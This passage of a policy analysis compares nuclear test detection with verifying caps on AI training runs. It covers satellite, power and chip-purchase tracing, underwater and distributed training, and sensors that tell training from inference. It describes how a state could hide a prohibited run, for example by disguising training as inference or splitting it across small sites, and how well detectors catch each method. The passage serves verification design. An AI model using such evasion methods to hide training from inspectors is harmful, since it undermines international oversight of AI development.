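### From overseeing training to overseeing inference

Barnett's plan does not cover the use of existing models. But if a successful breach meant that a dangerous model might be in circulation, inspectors would also have to look for its use. They could search for forbidden kinds of work, such as weapons development or automated AI research, or permit only approved models.

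Inspectors would have far more places to check. A country with a million H100-equivalents can have at most 100 clusters of 10,000 chips, the low end of Barnett's estimate for training a frontier model. The same chips could instead form 125,000 eight-chip servers, and one server with enough memory can run a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro. The draft agreement's exemption for small clusters would leave many of these servers unmonitored. Countries that had complied with the agreement would also face the new inspections, since the missing copy might be on their territory.

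Monitoring would not always have to reach that far. If the model is dangerous only when thousands of copies work together, monitoring the large data centres that inspectors already watch may be enough. Barnett makes a similar point about models that become dangerous only when they run for a very long time on each problem. Some breaches could therefore be contained, although the developer may not know at first which kind of model it has.

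### Does a hidden model lose its value?

A less worried view is that a hidden or stolen model soon becomes obsolete. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that if a theft takes months or years, the model may no longer be worth much by the time the thief has all of it. That is plausible today. Open models lag leading closed ones by four months, so a thief who needs 200 days to extract a leading closed model could probably have downloaded an equally good open model more than two months before finishing.

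The release of better models only lowers a model's value relative to others. A model that can help someone make a pathogen will still have that ability, though better models may improve the defences.

The argument also depends on other developers continuing to advance. Under a complete halt they don't, and a 200-day theft still yields one of the strongest models in the world. A cap on computation falls in between, because developers can still make progress below it. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a cheat used ten times the permitted amount, law-abiding developers would need about two years to catch up at the slow end of that range and about seven months at the fast end. But Barnett also wants to restrict the research behind those gains, because it would eventually let people train dangerous models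 on small, unmonitored clusters. Slowing that research would also prolong a hidden model's lead.

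## How is a nuclear test detected, and what can be missed?

Inspectors need a fast signal to catch a forbidden training run before it ends. Nuclear test detection sets a high standard for speed. Instruments in other countries, thousands of kilometres away, record the shaking from a large underground explosion within minutes.

### From the blast to the seismograph

An underground nuclear explosion releases its energy in about a millionth of a second. It vaporises and melts the nearest rock and crushes the rock around that. Farther out, the pressure is too low to break the rock, so the rock compresses and springs back, sending a seismic wave outwards.

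The two most important kinds of wave are P waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel, as sound does in air, and S waves, which shake it from side to side. P waves typically travel at 8 kilometres per second and S waves at 4.5, so they reach a station 720 kilometres away in 90 and 160 seconds respectively. An analyst can use the 70-second gap to calculate the distance to the source, and readings from several stations to fix its position.

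The instruments also pick up wind, traffic and ocean waves, so software has to find the signal in constant noise. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes the standard method, which compares the average shaking over a short period with the average over a longer one and flags a detection when the ratio passes a set value. Many stations are arrays of sensors spread over several kilometres. Combining their recordings cancels out much of the noise, and sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of sensors, so sixteen sensors are up to four times as sensitive as one.

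### Explosion or earthquake?

Earthquakes and mining blasts far outnumber nuclear tests. Kitov counts more than 5,000 recorded events between 2003 and 2025, or about four a week, in a region that includes Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site.

An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, which makes strong P waves and comparatively weak S waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault, which makes much stronger S waves. The first movement of the ground after an explosion is a push away from the source at every station, while an earthquake pushes towards some stations and pulls away from others. Many earthquakes also start deeper than anyone could bury a bomb.

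Analysts can also compare a new recording with older ones from the same area. In February 2022, a magnitude 4.8 event occurred near Lop Nur. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk found in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (2022) that the event's waves looked more like those of earlier earthquakes in the region than those of China's past tests. Seismologists were much less able to tell earthquakes from tests in 1963, when negotiators argued over inspections.

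Analysts can't tell from seismic waves whether an explosion was nuclear, because a large enough chemical explosion produces the same pattern. To confirm that it was nuclear, they need radioactive material from the explosion.

### Confirmation from the air

A nuclear explosion splits uranium or plutonium atoms into lighter ones, including radioactive forms of the gas xenon. In an underground test, most of the other products stay trapped in the melted rock, but xenon hardly reacts with anything and can seep to the surface through cracks. Wind then carries it across borders. Monitoring stations pump in large amounts of air, separate out the xenon and measure its radiation.

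Nuclear reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon. Analysts therefore compare the proportions of different xenon isotopes, which decay at different rates, and use weather records to work out where the gas came from.

Xenon from a nuclear test may reach monitoring stations late or not at all. After North Korea's test of February 2013, a station in Japan detected xenon 55 days later. One of the main forms, xenon-133, loses half its radioactivity every 5.2 days, so less than a thousandth of the original amount remained. The stations found no xenon from North Korea's 2009 test, although the seismic signal was clear.

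Scientists can also use each method to check the other. After another scientist proposed that radioactive traces were evidence of two small North Korean tests in April and May 2010, Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012) looked for matching seismic signals. They concluded that any such explosion would have to be very small, below about magnitude 2, to escape detection.

### The monitoring system and its record

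The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs the International Monitoring System. The CTBTO (2026) says that 307 of its planned 337 facilities are certified and operating. The 1996 treaty divides them as follows:

| Technology | Planned facilities | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 stations | Waves in the ground |
| Radionuclide | 80 stations and 16 laboratories | Radioactive particles and, at half of the stations, xenon |
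| Infrasound | 60 stations | Very low-pitched sound in the air |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 stations | Sound in the oceans |

Fifty of the seismic stations form the primary network. According to Kitov, at least three of these should be within 20 degrees (about 2,200 kilometres) of any point on the continents.

The system detected all six tests that North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017, but these were not difficult to detect. The seismologist Keith Koper recalls in The Christian Science Monitor's *Nukes or quakes?* that the nature of North Korea's tests was very clear within hours, because they were much bigger than the tiny tremor he and his colleagues were then debating.

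Baker found no known major failure in the monitoring system's record. However, North Korea wanted the world to know about its tests, so detecting them is little evidence of how the system would perform against a state trying to hide one. India announced two tests on 13 May 1998, each with a yield below one kiloton, but seismologists abroad found no clear signal from either, although the monitoring system was then far from complete.

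### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists measure an event's size as a magnitude, on a scale where each whole step means ten times as much ground movement. For well-buried explosions in hard rock, a widely used relation is

**magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons).**

An explosion with ten times the yield therefore adds 0.75 to the magnitude, which means 5.6 times as much ground movement.

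| Yield | Calculated magnitude |
|---|---|
| 10 tonnes of TNT | 2.95 |
| 500 tonnes | 4.2 |
| 1 kiloton | 4.45 |
| 15 kilotons (roughly the Hiroshima bomb) | 5.3 |
| 150 kilotons | 6.1 |

The constants depend on geology. Dry, porous rock uses up energy as its pores collapse, so less of the energy leaves as seismic waves. The deeper rock beneath Nevada is relatively hot and absorbs much of the signal, while the old, cold rock beneath the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan lets more through. An explosion of the same yield therefore produced a lower magnitude in Nevada than in Kazakhstan.

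This had political consequences. If an analyst uses a first constant that is 0.3 too low, a permitted 150-kiloton test looks like one of nearly 380 kilotons. The constants for the two test sites differed by about that much or somewhat more, and American officials spent much of the 1980s accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the 150-kiloton limit. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion up close at its test site, which helped to settle how to read the seismic records. The limit, agreed in 1974, entered into force only in 1990. SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis from a Berlin research institute, attributes the delay to allegations of cheating and mutual distrust.

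Even with the right constants, an error of 0.2 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of almost two. A limit set at a particular yield therefore needs a wide margin. The 1996 treaty avoids this problem by banning nuclear explosions of every size, but that includes some that nobody can reliably detect.

### Where detection becomes unreliable

The CTBTO says its system can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. Below that size, detection gradually becomes harder. Fewer stations pick up the signals, which are harder to distinguish from noise and from small earthquakes, which are far more common than large ones. Kitov estimates that the official catalogue for the Lop Nur region is complete only down to about magnitude 4.0, which corresponds to about 250 tonnes by the formula above.

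The limit is lower near known test sites, because software can compare new recordings with the detailed wave pattern of an earlier event at almost the same place and find signals that the standard method misses. Kitov estimates a roughly tenfold improvement. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2020 report by two experts at an American weapons laboratory, who thought that this method could reveal explosions of a few tonnes at known sites. On 30 September 2026, the United States set off an underground chemical explosion to improve its detection of low-yield tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

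The surroundings of an explosion can also weaken its seismic signal, making a test look much smaller than it was. Liang notes a 2012 finding by the US National Academies of Sciences that a state couldn't be sure in advance how well this would work. If the state miscalculated, its test might be detected.

### The dispute over 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, the American official Thomas DiNanno accused China of having conducted a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of weakening the signals of its tests to hide them. According to Liang, this was the first time that Washington had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the test ban. (China has signed the treaty but, like the United States, has not ratified it.)

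The CTBTO replied the same day that its system had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that more detailed analysis since then had not changed that finding.

Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave more details, which NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports. He said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, about 720 kilometres away, and he saw "very little possibility" that it was anything other than a single explosion. In a second statement, the CTBTO confirmed that it had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, but said this data alone was not enough to assess their cause with confidence.

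The two statements are compatible, because recording a tremor is easier than identifying what caused it. China's last ten tests at Lop Nur, between 1990 and 1996, had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). The weakest moved the ground about 140 times as much as a magnitude 2.75 event.

Independent seismologists were cautious. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, also found a small signal from the area. Its P waves were strong relative to its S waves, as expected from an explosion. But NORSAR warned that natural earthquakes can look similar, especially when the evidence comes from one good station, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. According to the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, Steven Gibbons, who had worked on the 2022 earthquake, noticed another signal from a similar direction about ten seconds earlier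 in the recording that the US government released.

Kitov instead searched three days of data from the region without knowing the alleged time. His software proposed 30 events that matched the patterns of earlier ones, 12 of them on 22 June. Most of the 30 fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests they came from mining and other industry. The search shows how busy the region is at low magnitudes, but it doesn't settle what happened on 22 June because no analyst had reviewed the candidates.

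SWP takes the American claim more seriously, though it too calls the evidence inconclusive. It cites a US estimate of 10 tonnes of TNT equivalent. (The hard-rock formula gives about 5 tonnes, which is reasonably close given that the formula is based on much larger tests.) SWP suggests that the surroundings weakened the signal and that the second event was the ground collapsing. The real yield would then be at least 200 to 400 tonnes, which SWP considers too large for the non-nuclear explosions that weapons programmes conduct legally.

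This argument depends heavily on the weakening. At 10 tonnes, a chemical explosion remains possible, so the case for a nuclear one depends on how the second signal is interpreted. The CTBTO placed the two events about 59 kilometres apart, but a collapse should be in the same place as the explosion that caused it. Either these were separate events, or the positions are off by tens of kilometres, which is plausible for such weak signals. The public evidence supports an explosion as one possible cause, but not Yeaw's near-certainty.

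China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. An inspection might settle the dispute, but the treaty permits inspections only once it is in force, which requires nine more ratifications. Inspectors would also need a more precise location, because the treaty limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres and 50 kilometres across, and the CTBTO's two positions wouldn't fit into a single area.

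### Four properties of a strong signature

Above a few hundred tonnes, the seismic signature of a nuclear test has four properties that make a ban much easier to verify.

- **It crosses borders.** Rock carries the waves to stations in other countries, whatever the testing state does at its frontier.
- **It needs no access.** Outsiders can detect and locate the explosion without the testing state's permission. For smaller or disputed events this no longer holds, which is why the treaty provides for inspections.
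- **It belongs to the banned act itself.** Nobody can set off a kiloton underground without shaking the ground. A satellite image of a new tunnel, by contrast, shows only that a state may be preparing a test. Earthquakes and chemical explosions make seismic waves too, but the wave pattern usually rules out the first and radioactive gases can rule out the second.
- **It scales with size.** A larger explosion makes a stronger signal. The tests that are hardest to detect are therefore also the smallest, and in general a state can learn less from them about large weapons.

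These properties give a warning only once the seismic waves have arrived, when it is too late to stop the test. A late warning is acceptable for a test ban but not for a cap on training runs. However, inspectors have more time to notice a large training run because it lasts for weeks.

Few other activities in a nuclear programme have such a strong signature. Enriching uranium, for example, produces no seismic waves that other countries can detect. If AI training lacks these four properties, it is harder to detect than a nuclear explosion but may be no harder to find than a secret enrichment plant.

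## What can outsiders see of a large training run?

A training run turns electricity into heat inside a building. It doesn't shake the ground or release radioactive gas, as a nuclear test can. Outsiders therefore have to look for the building, its cooling equipment, its electricity supply, its network connections or the purchases of its chips.

### The power that two training runs need

An H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts at full load. The rest of the server, the network equipment and the cooling roughly double that, so 1.4 kilowatts per H100-equivalent is a fair working figure. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would draw 140 megawatts (MW), which is between two published estimates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, gives about 130 MW, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, by Teague, Rajmohan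 and Muehlhaeuser (2026), gives about 150 MW.

Take a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40 percent of peak:

**5 × 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days.**

The larger run draws 140 MW throughout. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the highest threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues, takes 29 days on 1,000 chips and draws 1.4 MW. Scher and Thiergart equate 6 MW with about 5,500 American homes, so the larger run uses as much electricity as about 128,000 homes and the smaller one as much as about 1,300.

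Newer chips need less electricity for the same work. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI, lists Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946 MW for 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 0.85 kW each before cooling. The larger run would draw 100 to 130 MW there, including cooling.

### The view from above

Satellites can photograph a site in any country without anybody's permission. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its analysts recognise AI data centres in commercial satellite images by a combination of cooling units on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They use the number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat the cooling can remove, and therefore how much electricity the chips can use.

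Epoch AI's analysts counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document implied almost the same figure. Most estimates are rougher, and Epoch AI expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook one kind of cooling unit for another and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

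Satellite images also give early warning. Data centres take months or years to build, and free, low-resolution images are enough to show when the land is cleared and the walls go up.

Epoch AI estimates that its list covers 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 78 percent, and warns that many sites below 100 MW may be missing. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, and the analysts often start from news reports, company announcements and public permits. Few of the owners were trying to hide anything, so the list, like the detection of North Korea's announced tests, is weak evidence of how well the method would work against a state that wanted secrecy. However, intelligence agencies have better tools than a research group.

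*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how detection gets harder as sites get smaller. Its power figures assume about 1 kilowatt per chip. Koopmanschap and Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for limits on AI.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | What else looks or behaves like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines, university campuses |
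| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Mid-size businesses, of which the United States has millions |

A cluster of 10,000 chips fits into about 2,000 square metres, but its cooling would look out of place on a building that size, because only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A cluster of 1,000 chips uses the same cooling equipment as a hotel, and an entire 100-chip installation fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

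One experiment supports a detection threshold near 10 MW. The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the threshold rests on this single analysis, and that more effort might reveal smaller sites. A search of a whole country would also produce false alarms. If a program scanned a million large buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have to check a thousand buildings that weren't data centres.

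Infrared images can also help show whether a site is running. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips and cooling never stop. But the thermal camera on the Landsat-8 satellite has a resolution of 100 metres, according to Teague and colleagues, so Koopmanschap and Barten's 10,000-chip building would fill only a fifth of one pixel. HotSat-2, a newer commercial satellite, has a resolution of 3.5 metres by day and night, which is sharp enough to find a hot roof, but factories also have hot roofs.

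### Electricity records and network traffic

A data centre can stand out in a utility's records because its electricity demand is high and almost constant, while most commercial buildings use much more by day than by night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate, with 70 percent confidence, of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. This estimate is probably too low because it misses some company-owned and Chinese sites. The same source estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW.

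An inspectorate could manage a list of even 335 to 1,325 sites, but other industries use similar amounts of power. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, and some reach 500 MW. A steady draw of 140 MW therefore indicates a large industrial user but not which kind, and a steady 1.4 MW could be a hospital.

A foreign government can't normally read another country's electricity records, so this method depends on the cooperation of the monitored state's utilities, or on spying. The records may also be incomplete, since some data centres have their own power plants. (Power measurements on individual servers reveal more, but they require access to the building.)

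Network traffic is a weak clue to a large training run. The chips exchange enormous amounts of data, because each calculates adjustments to the weights that must be combined with those from the other chips. But if the run takes place in a single data centre, this traffic stays on the internal network. The outside connection mostly carries training data in and saved copies of the model out, and neither has to be continuous. At about four bytes per token, the 32 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V4 Pro come to 128 terabytes, which a link of 10 gigabits per second can carry in a little over a day, while the run itself would take weeks.

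A site that serves customers constantly exchanges data with them, so a large data centre with very little outside traffic might be training a model, but it might also be running weather simulations. Outsiders can usually learn how much data moved and between which addresses, but not what it contained, because most internet traffic is encrypted.

### Following the purchases

A hundred thousand H100s cost $3.1 billion at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, excluding the building. Spending on that scale leaves evidence in the form of contracts, loans and deliveries. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so their suppliers' public statements and private documents could also expose a hidden site. A thousand chips cost $31 million, a large purchase for a university but a small one for a government.

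Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving something like a million chips unaccounted for. If those were H100-equivalents, they would be enough for ten runs the size of the 140 MW example, or for a thousand of the smaller ones at once.

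Purchase records have an advantage over every other trace because the purchase comes before the training. But although they identify the chips' owner, they don't show where the owner keeps the chips or what the owner will do with them three years later.

Scher and Thiergart nevertheless prefer following chips to searching for data centres. Most data centres contain no AI chips, while fewer than 20 factories in the world make the advanced ones. They expect a state that already has 5,000 unmonitored chips to be able to hide them, and they doubt that any verification system could rest mainly on finding secret sites. They are more optimistic about finding sites with over 50,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they only have to search for hidden chips made before the agreement.

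### A building is not a training run

Analysts who find a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents and estimate its power correctly still don't know whether anyone is training a large model in it. The chips could be running models that answer customers' questions, or running hundreds of small experiments.

Outsiders can sometimes estimate a data centre's computing power without knowing who uses it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of power for computing equipment, and it lists four likely types of chip, but it gives the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". Epoch AI says it sometimes doesn't know who uses a data centre or what share of it they use, even when the rest of its analysis is right. AI companies rent much of their computing power, and the contracts are often secret.

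A prohibited run is harder to detect at the largest sites. The run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 9 percent of Colossus 2. Epoch AI says that data centres typically use an average of 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A prohibited run could therefore take up less capacity than a site normally leaves unused. Even perfect satellite images would show the same buildings before and during the run.

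Seismic waves from a nuclear test cross borders, can be detected without access to the test site, come from the banned act itself and get stronger with the size of the explosion. Images of large data centres meet the first two conditions fairly well. Electricity records and network traffic data mostly don't, because someone inside the country has to supply them.

These traces all come from having and running a large number of chips, not from training specifically. Having and running that many chips is legal today and would stay legal under most proposals.

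These signatures also grow with the number of chips rather than with total FLOP. Ten thousand chips could complete the larger run in four years while drawing 14 MW, whereas a state testing a 150-kiloton weapon cannot spread the explosion over years. A seismologist can estimate the size of a test from its magnitude, but an analyst can infer at most the speed of a training run from a data centre's power demand. To estimate the run's size, the analyst would also have to know when it began and ended, and that the chips did nothing else in that time.

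Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with factories, and before 1991 foreign intelligence agencies failed to recognise some of Iraq's secret nuclear sites. But identifying an undeclared enrichment plant is enough to establish a violation. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires clusters to be declared, so an undeclared cluster would also be a violation, whatever its chips were doing. A satellite image followed by an inspection could prove a breach of that rule, but would not be enough to prove a breach of a run cap. Under a run cap without a duty to declare hardware, satellite analysts would therefore have very little to report.

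### Stricter caps on smaller runs

Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that set an absolute limit on training compute. One sets it at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The next table shows the smallest cluster that could reach various limits in 100 days, assuming 40 percent of peak throughput and 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

| Run cap (FLOP) | H100-equivalents needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
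| 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 41 MW |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 405 MW |

A site that could break the loosest cap within 100 days would be one of the largest AI data centres in the world. Epoch AI lists only five above 450 MW. A site that could break the strictest cap in the same time might use no more power than an office block. Each tenfold reduction in the cap cuts the power needed for a prohibited run tenfold, which makes the run harder to spot and adds many more buildings to the list of possible sites.

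Very small nuclear tests are also hard to detect, but a state usually learns less from them. AI algorithms keep getting more efficient, so governments have to keep lowering the compute cap to prevent the same capability. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden hardware to fail before other parts of an agreement do. They think outsiders could find most sites of at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody deliberately concealed them. If sites were actively hidden, they can't rule out secret ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest of these would be difficult to conceal.

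### Data centres under the sea

Teague and colleagues asked whether a state could evade this kind of search by training a frontier model on the seabed. They assumed 100,000 H100-equivalents drawing 150 to 200 MW. Existing underwater data centres are far smaller. A Microsoft capsule that spent two years off Orkney drew 240 kW, so a 140 MW run would need the power of almost 600 such capsules.

They found that supplying power and cooling would be feasible but maintenance would be a severe obstacle. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. Many repairs require a technician to unplug or clean something by hand.

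Teague and colleagues' main finding for treaty design is that an underwater data centre is easiest to detect while somebody is building or servicing it. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the power cables that a large site would need. Few shipyards can make the pressure hulls. Teague and colleagues recommend monitoring these ships and shipyards, and suggest that an agreement could provide for underwater sensors or surveys. A sensor that picked up the hum of electrical equipment would not show whether it came from a data centre, a wind farm or a pumping station. They judge hiding a data centre underwater to be much harder than hiding one on land, but don't dismiss it entirely.

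### Training across many small sites

The other worry is that a developer could divide one training run among many small sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated this for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft. He asked whether such a run could exceed the thresholds in existing laws and proposals while the authorities were actively looking for it. He assumed that each site had at most 16 H100-equivalents and only an ordinary internet connection.

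The answer depends on how long a developer would be willing to wait. Rahman sets a limit of 740 days, using an argument from earlier work at Epoch AI. A developer who starts later can buy better chips, use better algorithms and spend more money. Let g be the combined yearly growth rate of all three. A run that ends on a fixed date and lasts T years gets T years of computing, but with the resources of its starting date, which are smaller by a factor of e^(−gT). The product T × e^(−gT) is greatest when

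**T = 1 ÷ g.**

Chip performance per dollar currently grows by a factor of about 1.37 a year, the efficiency of training algorithms by 3, and spending on frontier runs by 3.5. The natural logarithms of these factors sum to 2.67. The longest sensible run, in years, is the reciprocal of that sum, 0.37, or four and a half months. For a world under the draft agreement, Rahman assumes annual growth of 6 percent in hardware, 50 percent in algorithms and 3 percent in spending. The sum then falls to 0.49, and the limit rises to just over two years.

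An agreement that slows AI progress therefore also makes slow violations more worthwhile. Spread over 740 days, the run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP needs fewer than 20,000 chips in a single data centre and draws 27 MW instead of 140 MW. But outsiders also have longer to discover it. If the chance of discovery were 5 percent a month, the cumulative chance would be 23 percent after five months and 71 percent after two years.

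Rahman concludes that distributed training could exceed all the thresholds he examined, at a cost that rises steeply with size. The resulting models would be worse than models trained efficiently in one place with the same number of FLOP. His simulated distributed run of 10^26 FLOP yields a model about as good as one from an efficient single-site run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

These are extrapolations. The largest published run with the family of methods he simulates used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the draft's upper limit, and he applies results from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to up to 250 times that number. He says the finding that such runs can cross the thresholds is robust, but that precise figures above 10^26 FLOP are very uncertain. He also assumes that the developer has enough good training data, which might not be true for the largest runs.

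Rahman recommends against monitoring internet traffic under a treaty, rating it very ineffective. He prefers a chip register, rewards and protection for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections, and a limit on the memory as well as the speed of unregistered clusters. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports that MIRI added the memory limit to the draft because of this research. Both sources say the limit would make a violator use about five times as many sites. MIRI says it would nearly double the cost, while Rahman's paper estimates an increase of roughly 50 percent for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

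MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such an operation secret, because many sites need many technicians and any of them might report it. That is plausible for the largest runs, but a run just above 10^24 FLOP would involve far fewer people. Rahman is also more cautious. He expects whistleblower programmes to be highly effective against private developers but not against governments, and he rates none of his recommended measures above medium effectiveness against the latter. A state that wanted to cheat would still need unregistered chips, so its chances of success would depend heavily on how accurately inspectors counted the existing stock when the agreement began.

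## Can instruments inside a data centre tell training from inference?

Inspectors inside a declared data centre can take measurements that satellites cannot, such as the current flowing into a single chip or the amount of data passing between two servers. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether these measurements can distinguish training from inference.

### Two patterns of work

Training a large model repeats the same cycle many thousands of times:

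1. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of examples through the model.
2. In the backward pass, they work back from the errors to calculate how each weight should change.
3. During synchronisation, groups of chips that have processed different examples exchange their calculated changes and average them.
4. In the weight update, the chips apply the averaged changes, and the next cycle begins.

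During training, chips draw the most power in the forward and backward passes of each cycle and less while they wait for data from each other. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published measurements in which the cycle takes about a second and power falls by around 30 percent during synchronisation. No chip can start the next cycle until the slowest has finished, so the power draw of thousands of chips rises and falls together.

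Inference has no such common rhythm. Requests arrive at different times and vary in length. A server first reads the whole prompt, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. It then generates the answer one token at a time, at a speed that depends mostly on how fast the chips can read their memory. Servers that run separate copies of a model don't have to wait for each other.

The contrast grows with the size of the site. If 10,000 chips swing in step, the total swing is 10,000 times that of one chip, but if they fluctuate independently, they mostly cancel out and the total is only about 100 times that of one chip.

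### Measurements on individual chips

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight language models and 25 non-AI workloads, one of which was an idle chip. They recorded each model during inference and three kinds of training. They then trained a program to sort the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work, and it classified 97 percent correctly when tested on models it had not been trained on.

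The weight update was the clearest sign of training. Its speed depends on memory rather than arithmetic, so the chip's current drops briefly during the update. Accuracy barely changed when Gargiulo and Kulp cut the number of readings 256-fold, which suggests that a much cheaper instrument would work. However, they ensured that every training recording contained at least one complete weight update, and a random five-second sample of a real run might not.

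They also made 680 recordings in which they tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. They tested each disguise on a detector that had learned only from the other three. The detector caught at least 99 percent of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent for the fourth. Adding a rule designed for the fourth disguise raised that to at least 98 percent, but the higher figure is weaker evidence that the detector would catch disguises nobody has tried yet. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

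Chips also have built-in sensors. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used a classifier to detect training from nine quantities read once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They tested it on 1,404 runs across nine models of Nvidia chip, including some runs on eight-chip servers. The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time overall, but 43 to 87 percent of the time on the hardest disguised workloads. It wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the runs that weren't training.

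Built-in sensors don't have to be installed, but the operator's own software passes on their readings, so Rahman and Tajdari have to assume that future chips will protect the readings from tampering. An external probe doesn't need that assumption, but somebody has to install and guard it.

### From one chip to a whole site

The most visible part of the training pattern comes from chips synchronising with each other, so a single chip's power draw lacks it. On one A100, an older Nvidia chip, Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle changed the power draw by only about 0.4 percent. A meter on a whole site should show a much larger swing in power, but it would also mix many jobs together and might take ten readings a second instead of ten million. The 97 percent result from a single H200 therefore doesn't show whether a site meter would do better or worse.

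Site-level recordings are proprietary, so Kimpson and colleagues simulated a site. One large job takes 90 percent of the computing power, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The detector must classify the large job as training or inference.

It can't simply look for one fixed frequency, because an overheating chip or a congested link can slow the whole cycle for seconds or hours. The program instead divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames. In each frame it measures how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between about 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It then searches for the path through the frames that stays on strong frequencies without jumping around too much:

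**score = (signal strength along the path − penalty for changes of frequency) ÷ number of frames**

If the best path scores above a set threshold, the program reports training. The technique comes from sonar and from searches for faint gravitational waves.

With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute windows, the program caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98 percent when the rhythm was steady but only 23 percent when it drifted moderately. A simple meter that takes two readings a second is enough, provided each reading averages over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate falls to 33 percent.

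A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a 1 percent false-alarm rate means about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues also combined evidence from successive windows, which cut false alarms to three in 2,000 simulated days of honest operation. They tested eight ways of hiding a training run, and most hid almost nothing. The most successful hid 73 percent of the windows, but the combined test still caught 87 percent of those runs within a day. Nearly all the other runs hidden this way would have escaped detection however long the meter ran. In experiments with a very small model, hiding a run this way took 93 percent more computation to reach the same result.

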